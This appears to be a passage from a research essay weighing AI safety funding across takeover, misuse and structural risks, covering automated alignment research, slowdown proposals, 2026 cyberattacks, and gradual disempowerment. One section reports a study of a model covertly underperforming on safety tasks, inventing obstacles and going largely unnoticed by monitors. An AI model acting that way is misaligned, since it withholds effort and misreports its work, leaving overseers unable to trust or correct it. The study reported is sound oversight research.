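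Finally, success in reducing either the multiplier or the original risks makes work on the other less valuable. If a treaty cuts the multiplier to 2, halving one of the original risks removes 1 percentage point instead of 1.5. Doing both lowers the total from 12% to 7%, a reduction of 5 points, whereas the reductions from doing each alone add up to 5.5. The overlap is small, so a funder who can afford both has little reason to treat them as alternatives.

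### What remains if takeoff is slow

In a slow takeoff, a dangerous model might arrive one year early instead of four. In the earlier example, it would arrive in 2033, when the country's defences were due anyway. Ord's four dangers would shrink too. For example, a company with a one-year lead would keep a lead of about a year.

If automation raised each of the four risks by only 20%, the total would be 4.8%. Removing automation's entire effect would lower the total by 0.8 percentage points, not much more than the 0.6 points from halving a single risk. It would also be much harder, because it would mean preventing every way automated AI research raises those risks.

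A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee slow change elsewhere, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a conservative scenario in which AI progress doesn't accelerate through AI improving its own software, but technology still makes a century or more of progress in ten years. The other dangers could then grow as fast as supporters of the focus on automated research fear, but the growth would come from AI used in drug companies, weapons laboratories and robot factories, which limits on automated AI research would not cover. Vaccines, secure hospital computers and checks on political power would help whichever kind of research had produced the threat.

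## What safety work on automated research has achieved

Spending on the safety of automated AI research is justified only if it can make that research less dangerous, even if a fast takeoff is nearly certain. By December 2026 this work had produced measurements, warning thresholds, experiments in automating safety research, and proposals to slow AI development. Nobody can observe the probability of an AI takeover, so we can't tell directly whether the work has lowered it and have to judge the work by intermediate results.

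Most of the results also come from AI companies, which have their own reasons to do such research, so outside funders can claim only part of the credit.

### Measurements and thresholds

In 2026, METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Regulators and safety researchers can now argue from data, although the measurements don't make any model safer. There is also a little data on how companies divide their computing power. According to Gan, Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026.

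A threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to strengthen its precautions. It helps only if the company can tell when a model has reached that level and then does something costly in response. METR found that it is already difficult to tell whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic has told investors that it delayed some releases to allow more time for safety measures, but it isn't clear that this threshold caused any of those delays.

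### Automating research that can be scored

Some researchers want AI systems to do most of the safety work too. The main reason, given in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, is that making advanced AI safe may require a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they already have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them.

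Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The usual score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets it to 70% scores 0.5. The paper reports that nine agents working in parallel scored 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, well above a baseline that human researchers had tuned. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

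*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) extended this kind of research to ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Agents proposed training methods and data for small open models, then repeatedly tested and improved their proposals. They had to raise several safety scores at once without much loss of general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements held up on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

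Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also reports results from 28 experienced people, who each had up to eight hours to design methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods did better. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. For example, if a model deceived users in 40% of test cases, the agents' method would reduce that to 6% and the human one to 32%.

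The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test and revise their methods, while the people had to submit theirs without seeing any results. The comparison therefore shows more about the value of easy, repeated experiments than about who has better ideas. But Chen and colleagues also found that the agents did no better when they started from human ideas. Where there is a good test for a failure, an expert's suggestions may already add little.

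This is the best evidence so far that work on automated research can reduce a risk, but it is limited evidence about the risk that people fear most. The target models were small, and a researcher could measure each failure before trying to fix it. An AI system that hid its aims until it could act on them might score perfectly on a deception test, leaving researchers no failure to measure.

### Research that nobody can score

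Much safety research can't be measured by a score, so somebody has to judge which project is worth doing, whether an experiment tested the right thing, and whether a reassuring result is true. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the first skill by asking models which of two proposals for safety experiments experienced researchers had preferred. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

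Random guessing on the 92 pairs would score 50% on average, and would match or beat the best model about 4% of the time. Because several models were tested, the chance that at least one would score this well by guessing is higher, so the result is weak evidence that any of them had useful judgement. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and they did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

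A commenter on the forum copy of *TASTE* calculated that the test's experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used little computing power and couldn't search the web. The labels also record which proposals the experts liked, not which would have worked. A model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes be right, but nobody could tell without running the experiments.

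*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why poor judgement could be dangerous as well as wasteful. If a company uses its current AI to work out how to make the next model safe, people can stop when they know the research has failed. But if the research contains mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, the company will wrongly believe the next model is safe and train it. This can happen without sabotage if the AI repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake on questions where people can't easily check the answer.

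*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes behavior closer to sabotage. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks, presented as either safety or capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks, without saying that it was doing worse work. A company that expected equal performance on both would get about three-eighths less safety research from the model than it had planned for.

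OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. For many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly. That makes the behaviour less sinister, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company couldn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee the same for its successor. The finding also counts in favour of the focus on automated research, since nobody would have run the comparison without a plan to hand safety work to AI.

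### What human work keeps its value

At $22 an hour, $100 million would buy about 4.5 million hours of agent research, as much time as 2,300 people work in a year. Stephen McAleese counted just over a quarter as many people working in technical AI safety in 2025. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, but agents are improving and people can run more of them. If this continues, AI systems will soon do far more safety research than people do, and the best way for human researchers to spend their time will change.

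Suppose a company's human staff can do one unit of safety research in a year, while its AI systems do 50, half of which is sound. If the staff spend the year improving how they check the AI's work, and this raises the sound share to 60%, the company gains five units of sound research, five times what the staff would have produced themselves. The benefit is larger if unsound research misleads people rather than merely being useless.

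If the AI systems did only five units, the same improvement would add half a unit, and the staff should do their own research. Checking becomes the better choice once AI does more than ten times as much research as people. In a slow takeoff, that point could be years away or never come, so people's own research would keep its value for longer.

A person who expects AI to do most of the research should therefore work on making that research trustworthy and well directed. That includes building tests for failures that can't yet be tested for, detecting when models hold back effort, choosing which problems to work on, and getting companies to reserve computing power for safety. Spending years refining a fix for a failure that agents can already measure and reduce makes less sense.

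Some of this work is at an early stage. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from Arcadia Impact and argues that researchers need better tools to inspect what agents did and decide whether the results are useful. AI could help build these tools. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using agents for experiments whose results people can check. Some of these experiments would test ways of evaluating other research, by examining either an agent's results or the process that produced them. People would then have better evaluation methods by the time they needed to judge work with no clear score.

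### Proposals to slow development

Several people who expect automated research to accelerate AI have proposed limits on its speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes four options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
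- a delay, for example nine months, before a company can use a new model for AI research
- a maximum risk of catastrophe, for example 1% a month for each company, as judged by outside assessors

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slowing progress to gain a year or two for safety research and testing. Employees of AI companies also published a statement on pacing in 2026.

The main result so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and independent audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. A company that slows down alone still risks losing customers to its rivals.

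Gan models three companies that race through a takeoff in 18 months and finds that a rule binding all of them would stretch it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company slowed down, the others would slow only part of the way, and most of that benefit would disappear. These figures depend on how strongly competition drives the companies, which Gan sets so that the model reproduces the assumed 18-month race. More generally, though, one company's restraint does little because each company gets the full reward for arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates.

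The focus on automated research has helped put the pace of AI development on the political agenda, but it hasn't yet produced an agreement that slows anyone down.

### What models of a takeoff assume

Slowing down reduces risk mainly if safety researchers use the extra time well. In October 2026, Gan published two models of this, one about where a company should get computing power for safety work and the other about what a regulator can promise.

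Both start with automated coding and end with AI that beats top experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from every later model. Half of this learning comes from watching the company's own products, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

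The most important number is how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured it. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's guess that the risk of losing control of AI during a takeoff would be 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation. He treats the regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. The automated research described above can't confirm or correct this figure, because nobody knows how much a better score on a deception test reduces the chance of takeover.

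Gan finds that raising safety's share of the company's computing power to about 15% throughout the takeoff, by reducing services to customers, would cut the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third on safety and reducing the share later would cut the risk to 51% for the same loss of services. Early safety work does more because three-quarters of the danger in the model falls in the last three months.

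The next table shows how much the results depend on productivity. It keeps the danger from the models themselves fixed, so the risk at full speed also changes.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with 5% of computing power on safety | Risk with 14.5% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed level | 98% | 97% |
| Half | 94% | 88% |
| As assumed | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times | 51% | 31% |

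At a quarter of the assumed productivity, nearly tripling safety's share achieves almost nothing.

It is also uncertain whether all the computing power for safety work should come from what customers would otherwise use. In the baseline, it should if customers can use more than about 64% of the company's computing power once the takeoff ends. Otherwise the company should slow its capabilities research as well. The answer changes for a company that already uses most of its computing power for research, because it can move some to safety with little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share is high enough to favour slowing research, though it also includes serving free users.

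The other model calculates whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the last AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes just under three months even if all computing power goes to safety, so all of them would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the 18-month takeoff plus the 12-month delay. If productivity were below 57% of the assumed level, the regulator could not keep both promises under any plan.

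In one plan, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its original development schedule. Its total computing power will have quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth for capabilities and can put the rest into safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level the risk falls to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months.

These percentages all rest on assumed numbers, and Gan calls them judgements rather than estimates. Some conclusions don't depend on the exact values. A regulator can't guarantee both a strict limit on risk and a deadline without knowing that safety research is at least somewhat productive. Slowing down can also raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because people are then exposed to dangerous models for longer. In that case, a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would raise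 the risk by about five percentage points.

### If takeoff lasts 36 months

Gan also runs both models with a takeoff twice as long.

| Result | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full speed (assumed) | 75% | 75% |
| Risk with extra early safety spending | 51% | 25% |
| Lowest productivity at which both promises might be possible, relative to the assumed level | 57% | 50% |
| Lowest productivity at which the year of safety research works | 69% | 59% |
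| Customer services lost over five years under that plan | 13% | 43% |

The extra safety spending removes about twice as much risk in the longer takeoff because knowledge has longer to build up. With safety at about 15% of computing power, the company learns 36% faster than usual. The additional knowledge lowers the danger from the last models by about 43% over 18 months and by 66% over 36 months. The year of safety research is much worse for customers, however, because they would get no service for 48 of the 60 months.

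The table shows a 75% risk at full speed even for longer takeoffs, but only because Gan adjusts the danger to keep it there. If a slower takeoff is less dangerous to begin with, as Forethought argues, safety spending would have less risk to remove. If the starting risk were 20%, for example, even eliminating it completely would remove fewer percentage points than the spending does in the 18-month case.

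The models don't show whether safety work has more leverage in a fast takeoff. Companies get more from spending the same share on safety when they have more time, but work done before a takeoff may matter more when there will be little time afterwards. The models can help a company decide how much computing power to give to safety, but they count only loss of control as a catastrophe, so a funder can't use them to choose between preventing takeover and preventing misuse.

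## The cost of neglecting misuse and structural risks if takeoff is slow

If takeoff is slow, people will live for many years with AI that can help an attacker or replace an office worker but is far from vastly superhuman. Misuse and structural risks will have longer to do damage, but everybody outside the safety field will also have longer to deal with them. The harm from neglecting these risks depends on which effect is larger.

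### How a longer takeoff adds to the danger

If misuse has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of a takeoff, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is 0.995ⁿ. The total risk is therefore about 1% over two years and 7% over fifteen. For a two-year takeoff to be as risky as a fifteen-year one, each year would have to be about seven times as dangerous.

This comparison assumes that the danger stops when takeoff ends, perhaps because vastly superhuman AI makes misuse easy to prevent. If the danger continued at the same rate afterwards, a slow takeoff would not by itself add risk, because people would face the same fifteen years of danger at any speed.

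Smaller harms also add up over a longer takeoff. If employers hired 50,000 fewer young people each year because of AI, the total would be 100,000 over a two-year takeoff and 750,000 over a fifteen-year one. The harm to each person may also grow, since someone who can't find a first job at 22 has less experience to offer at 27.

The usual reply is that fifteen years is long enough for governments to pass laws and for companies to secure their computers, which would lower the annual risk. But the risk could rise if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

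| Annual risk, starting at 0.5% | Total over 2 years | Total over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth each year | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Stays the same | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| Rises by a tenth each year | 1.0% | 14.8% |

Over two years it hardly matters whether defenders keep up. Over fifteen years it can change the total sixfold.

The safety field also has less to add when other people respond. Suppose a programme could halve the annual risk from the first year. Over a slow, fifteen-year takeoff, it would remove 3.6 percentage points of risk if nobody else would ever do the same, but only 0.7 points if governments would have done so by the start of the fourth year. Over a two-year takeoff, it would remove 0.5 points. A slow takeoff therefore makes the programme about seven times as valuable if nobody else acts, but only about one and a half times as valuable if governments act within three years.

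### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Events in autumn 2026 give some idea of how well other people respond. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used programs that let AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Developers had made these programs for security teams to test their own defences. Attackers ran them on cheap open models, or on commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to attack the European Commission in October.

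The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness. An agent can find an old access key in minutes, when previously the key might have lain around for years without causing trouble. Organisations could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen by following established good practice. The agents' activity was also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

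This finding supports both sides of the argument. Defenders don't have to wait for a research breakthrough, because they already know what to do. But many organisations had ignored the same advice for years, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and that "The timeline is not years, it is months". The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix flaws that AI had uncovered.

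Software makers did respond quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by early November, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet reliable enough.

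Japan has better numbers because companies there must report breaches of personal data within days. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives 166 reports of unauthorised access in April, 163 in May and 185 in June. There were 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, roughly nine times the rate from April to June.

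The number of separate attacks probably rose by less, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey by MM Research Institute, which counted 237 breaches in November. It traced 52 of them to outside services such as email distribution platforms, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. On 13 November, an attack on a single provider, Plaid, exposed data from about 2,200 companies.

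The regulator's counts also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the figures, says only that people think AI tools helped with many of the breaches. The timing fits what the NCSC saw in Britain, so it is plausible that AI played a large role. The reports leave out most financial and telecommunications firms, so the total may be higher.

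Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that the Japanese government promised a package of emergency measures several weeks into the surge in leaks. By then, companies had reported leaks affecting about 260 million people since April, counting some people more than once. A response within months would be quick compared with a fifteen-year takeoff, but this one came after most of the damage.

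### How much AI mattered in the Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, based on the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool he found through a search engine. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September, a person posing as a project director contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

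On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a script with stolen credentials and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, before moving on to others. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denied it.

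Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that AI was making hacking "so much easier", in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). But Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the only new element was Binance's own AI tool. He said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers otherwise relied on old methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and that "None of it required a model". Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods.

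The theft's speed is weak evidence that AI was used, because an ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes too. Zhao and Segal also have commercial interests. Zhao founded an exchange and may prefer to blame AI rather than the exchange's permissions, and Segal sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls. The only use of AI that Binance documented was the step on 20 October, and nobody has shown that the attackers would have failed without it. The theft is therefore poor evidence that stronger safeguards on commercial models would have helped, and better evidence for limiting what a company's internal AI tools can access.

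The attack also shows how strongly some companies want to defend themselves. Three rivals, Tether, Circle and Coinbase, quickly froze part of the money, and by 3 November about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted. Binance promised to cover customers' losses. It also said it would spend more on AI-enabled detection and set up a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. The remaining loss, about $3.45 billion, is twice what four leading AI safety funders together expected to give in 2026. A company that can lose that much in one attack has enough reason to care about security without a foundation's encouragement.

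### What safety researchers could have changed

More people working on AI misuse in 2024 and 2025 would probably not have prevented the autumn surge. In nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw, the attackers succeeded because organisations had neglected routine security, and a few hundred researchers couldn't have secured those organisations' computers. The researchers might have helped in a few places where a small effort helps many victims.

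One such point is the supply of models. Researchers could have worked on safeguards that are hard to remove from open models. But every developer of a capable open model would have to use them, since attackers need only one unprotected model. AI companies are better placed to act against illegal resellers, because they can see which accounts send unusual traffic. Outsiders could have pressed them to act sooner.

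Securing shared services is more promising. Suppose $10 million could either pay for thorough security work at 20 providers that each serve 1,000 companies, or help 500 companies individually at $20,000 each. If the work is equally effective, securing the providers protects 20,000 companies instead of 500. The breach at Plaid suggests the difference could be large in practice. However, a provider with thousands of paying customers should be able to afford its own security work.

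Safety research focused on automated AI research might have helped with Binance's internal tool without changing its main subject, because the restrictions that AI control researchers design for untrustworthy agents could also contain an honest agent that a hacker has taken over. Somebody would still have had to turn these methods into products that ordinary companies could use.

Cyberattacks therefore support the critics' case less than the headlines suggest. The harm grew quickly and others responded late, but most of the work left undone was routine and fell to the organisations at risk. The best remaining use for safety funding is probably to help those that can't pay for this work, such as small hospitals, and to campaign for minimum standards.

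### Why biological misuse is different

The argument that other people will deal with the risk is much weaker for engineered pandemics. A bank that buys better security protects its own money. But if an office owner installs germ-killing lamps, much of the benefit goes to people whom the office workers would otherwise have infected elsewhere, so the owner has too little reason to buy them. A vaccine maker earns little from a disease that nobody has caught yet. Governments and foundations have to pay for most of the preparation, and voters can't see the outbreaks that a government prevents.

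Failures in biology are also harder to undo than failures in cyber defence. After the Binance theft, other companies froze some of the money, and after a breach an organisation can change its passwords and restore its backups. Nobody can recall a virus once it spreads from person to person. If attackers make 100 attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. In cyber defence, stopping 99 of 100 attacks would be an excellent record, and defenders would learn from the one that succeeded. If the attacks were biological, there could be a 63% chance of a pandemic.

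Over a slow takeoff, this difference changes which danger matters most. Suppose that the 0.5% annual risk is initially split equally between cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and that commercial defenders reduce the cyber risk by a fifth each year while the biological risk stays the same because few people have a reason to work on it. Over fifteen years, the cyber risk comes to about 1.2% and the biological risk to 3.7%, so pandemics account for about three-quarters of the total.

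Both halves are invented, however, and the true risk from biology is very uncertain. The attackers in Britain and Japan needed little more than software, which is not enough to make a pathogen, so the surge in breaches is a bad guide to how fast biological misuse will grow. If the annual risk from engineered pandemics is 0.01% instead of 0.25%, the total risk over fifteen years is only 0.15%.

Even so, the case for more work against misuse is strongest for pandemic preparedness. A single failure could be irreversible, few companies will pay for defences, and many of those defences would also work against natural diseases. A planner who put substantial weight on slow takeoff in 2025 would have needed a good reason to leave this work out, such as confidence that other funders were already supporting it adequately.

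### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that structural risks could be as bad as AI takeover. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages and the customer earns wages too. About 60% of American economic output goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by boycotting a company, but much of their influence comes from the systems being unable to run without them.

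People have less influence if AI does their work more cheaply. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now, so it has less reason to listen to them. Culture could also change as AI produces more of what people watch and read and becomes a companion to many of them.

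Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with using one system to repair another. They argue that if a government taxed AI companies to pay everybody an income, for example, citizens would become dependent on the state just when the state needed them less. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people would struggle to afford land and energy even while the economy grew quickly by the usual measures.

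Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't solve this problem, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. Research on aligning automated AI researchers would therefore help little, except by preventing a takeover along the way. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

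In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that this scenario leaves out conflict. People in it slide towards disaster without serious opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Historically, people have organised against inventions, changed how they used them, and made different decisions in different countries. Jedlička expects similar reactions to AI, so he considers current trends a poor guide to where it leads. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

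Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken. A strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and an AI-equipped police force could predict a protest and stop it. If they are right, opposition works best early, while employers and governments still need people, and neglecting institutions during the first years of a slow takeoff would be especially harmful. If Jedlička is right, people will push back whether or not AI safety funders help them, so neglect by the safety field does less harm. But the conflict itself could do serious damage, and neither paper gives a way to estimate how likely these outcomes are.

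### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more hopeful conclusion from slow change in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk, so that society can absorb attacks and accidents without having to predict each one. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, for instance by funding research on how people use AI.

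A journal club's summary of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists four kinds of measure. One kind protects democratic institutions and civil society, another builds the technical and political capacity that defences will need, and a third helps whatever AI turns out to be like. The fourth makes sense only if AI remains under human control, so it is also a bet that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI.

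"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that drastic measures designed to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a law that let only a few companies build powerful models might make misaligned AI easier to prevent, but it might also concentrate power and leave other people less able to defend themselves. The focus on AI takeover would then do harm as well as use money. Testing models and monitoring research agents don't cause this harm, so the objection applies to only some of the policies that come from that focus.

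In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI could transform what it means to be human even if jobs change slowly. A review in Jotwell, where law professors recommend recent scholarship, finds their essay important but says its argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as job losses and deepfakes. A reader can accept that AI will spread slowly and still want those laws now.

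Supporters of resilience also disagree with people who worry about gradual disempowerment. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is "on track", and he recommends promoting the spread of AI and improving resilience. Kulveit and colleagues sometimes suggest the opposite, such as limiting how much AI can decide alone and taxing AI revenue to support human work. So a funder who decides to spend more on structural risks still has to choose between competing theories of the danger.

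### What is known about jobs and military targeting

Structural harm may already be visible in work and war. The evidence on young workers is mixed. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment in the exposed occupations.

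Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence of AI substantially reducing hiring (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

These results are compatible, because AI may affect some countries or occupations first, and a fall in hiring can take years to show in total employment. If a company with 1,000 staff cuts its yearly intake of young people from 50 to 40, it has 1% fewer staff after a year, which is easy to miss. If it keeps the intake at 40 for ten years, it has 10% fewer, assuming that other hiring and departures don't change. Critics have this kind of slow build-up in mind, but nobody can yet say whether it has begun. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty fairly cheaply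 by following hiring in the same companies over several years.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised a different worry, that armed forces will trust AI too much when rushed. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

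A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long a person spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners may prepare targets weeks ahead. The public record doesn't show how long anybody checked the school, or whether human analysts using the same old intelligence would have made the same mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September).

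The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* reported that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. If the head of the company that supplied the model can't find out, outside safety researchers probably can't either. More effort from them could support demands for records and independent investigations, but they would still need the Pentagon's cooperation.

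### Why structural work is easy to neglect

A Japanese company that loses personal data has to tell the regulator, which publishes a count, but no company has to report that its staff have stopped questioning an AI system's recommendations. Employers, AI companies and governments can each plausibly say that lost jobs or lost influence are somebody else's responsibility. The table gives a rough judgement of who has reason to pay for defence against each danger, and what the safety field might add.

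| Danger | Who already has reason to pay | What the safety field might add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and data breaches | Companies that would lose money or customers | Limits on internal AI tools; help for small organisations |
| Engineered pandemics | Governments, some foundations | Early funding for defences that few customers will buy |
| Job losses | Governments, trade unions | Better evidence; plans that are ready before losses grow |
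| Over-reliance in war | Armed forces, legislatures | Independent testing; pressure for disclosure |
| Gradual loss of influence | Nobody in particular | Ways to measure it; basic research |

Work on structural risks also produces results slowly, and they are hard to recognise. A researcher who lowers a model's score on a deception test can show a funder the improvement within weeks. To track human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, but they admit that researchers often have nothing to compare these figures with. If AI made a fifth of a company's major decisions, that might be harmless delegation or a serious loss of control. A grantmaker who insists on measurable progress will therefore favour other subjects, even if they think structural risks are just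 as important. Some of the work also has to begin years before anyone needs it, so the grantmaker may have moved on before it succeeds or fails.

People disagree most about whether extra effort would achieve anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a rule that costs companies money gives them a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. They see more hope in stronger democratic processes and in AI systems that represent people's interests, but both need research that has barely begun. Work on job losses looks more manageable, since governments already run unemployment benefits and retraining schemes, but a safety researcher with a background in machine learning may have little to offer a labour ministry.

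Suppose better unemployment benefits would prevent $20 billion of harm in each year of heavy job losses, and a $10 million programme might persuade a government to introduce them a year sooner. If the chance of success is 1%, the programme prevents $200 million of harm on average, twenty times its cost. If the chance is 0.01%, it prevents $2 million, a fifth of its cost. Nobody has good enough records of similar programmes to tell which figure is closer. A funder therefore has better reason to pay for several small trials than to ignore the problem or move half its budget into it.
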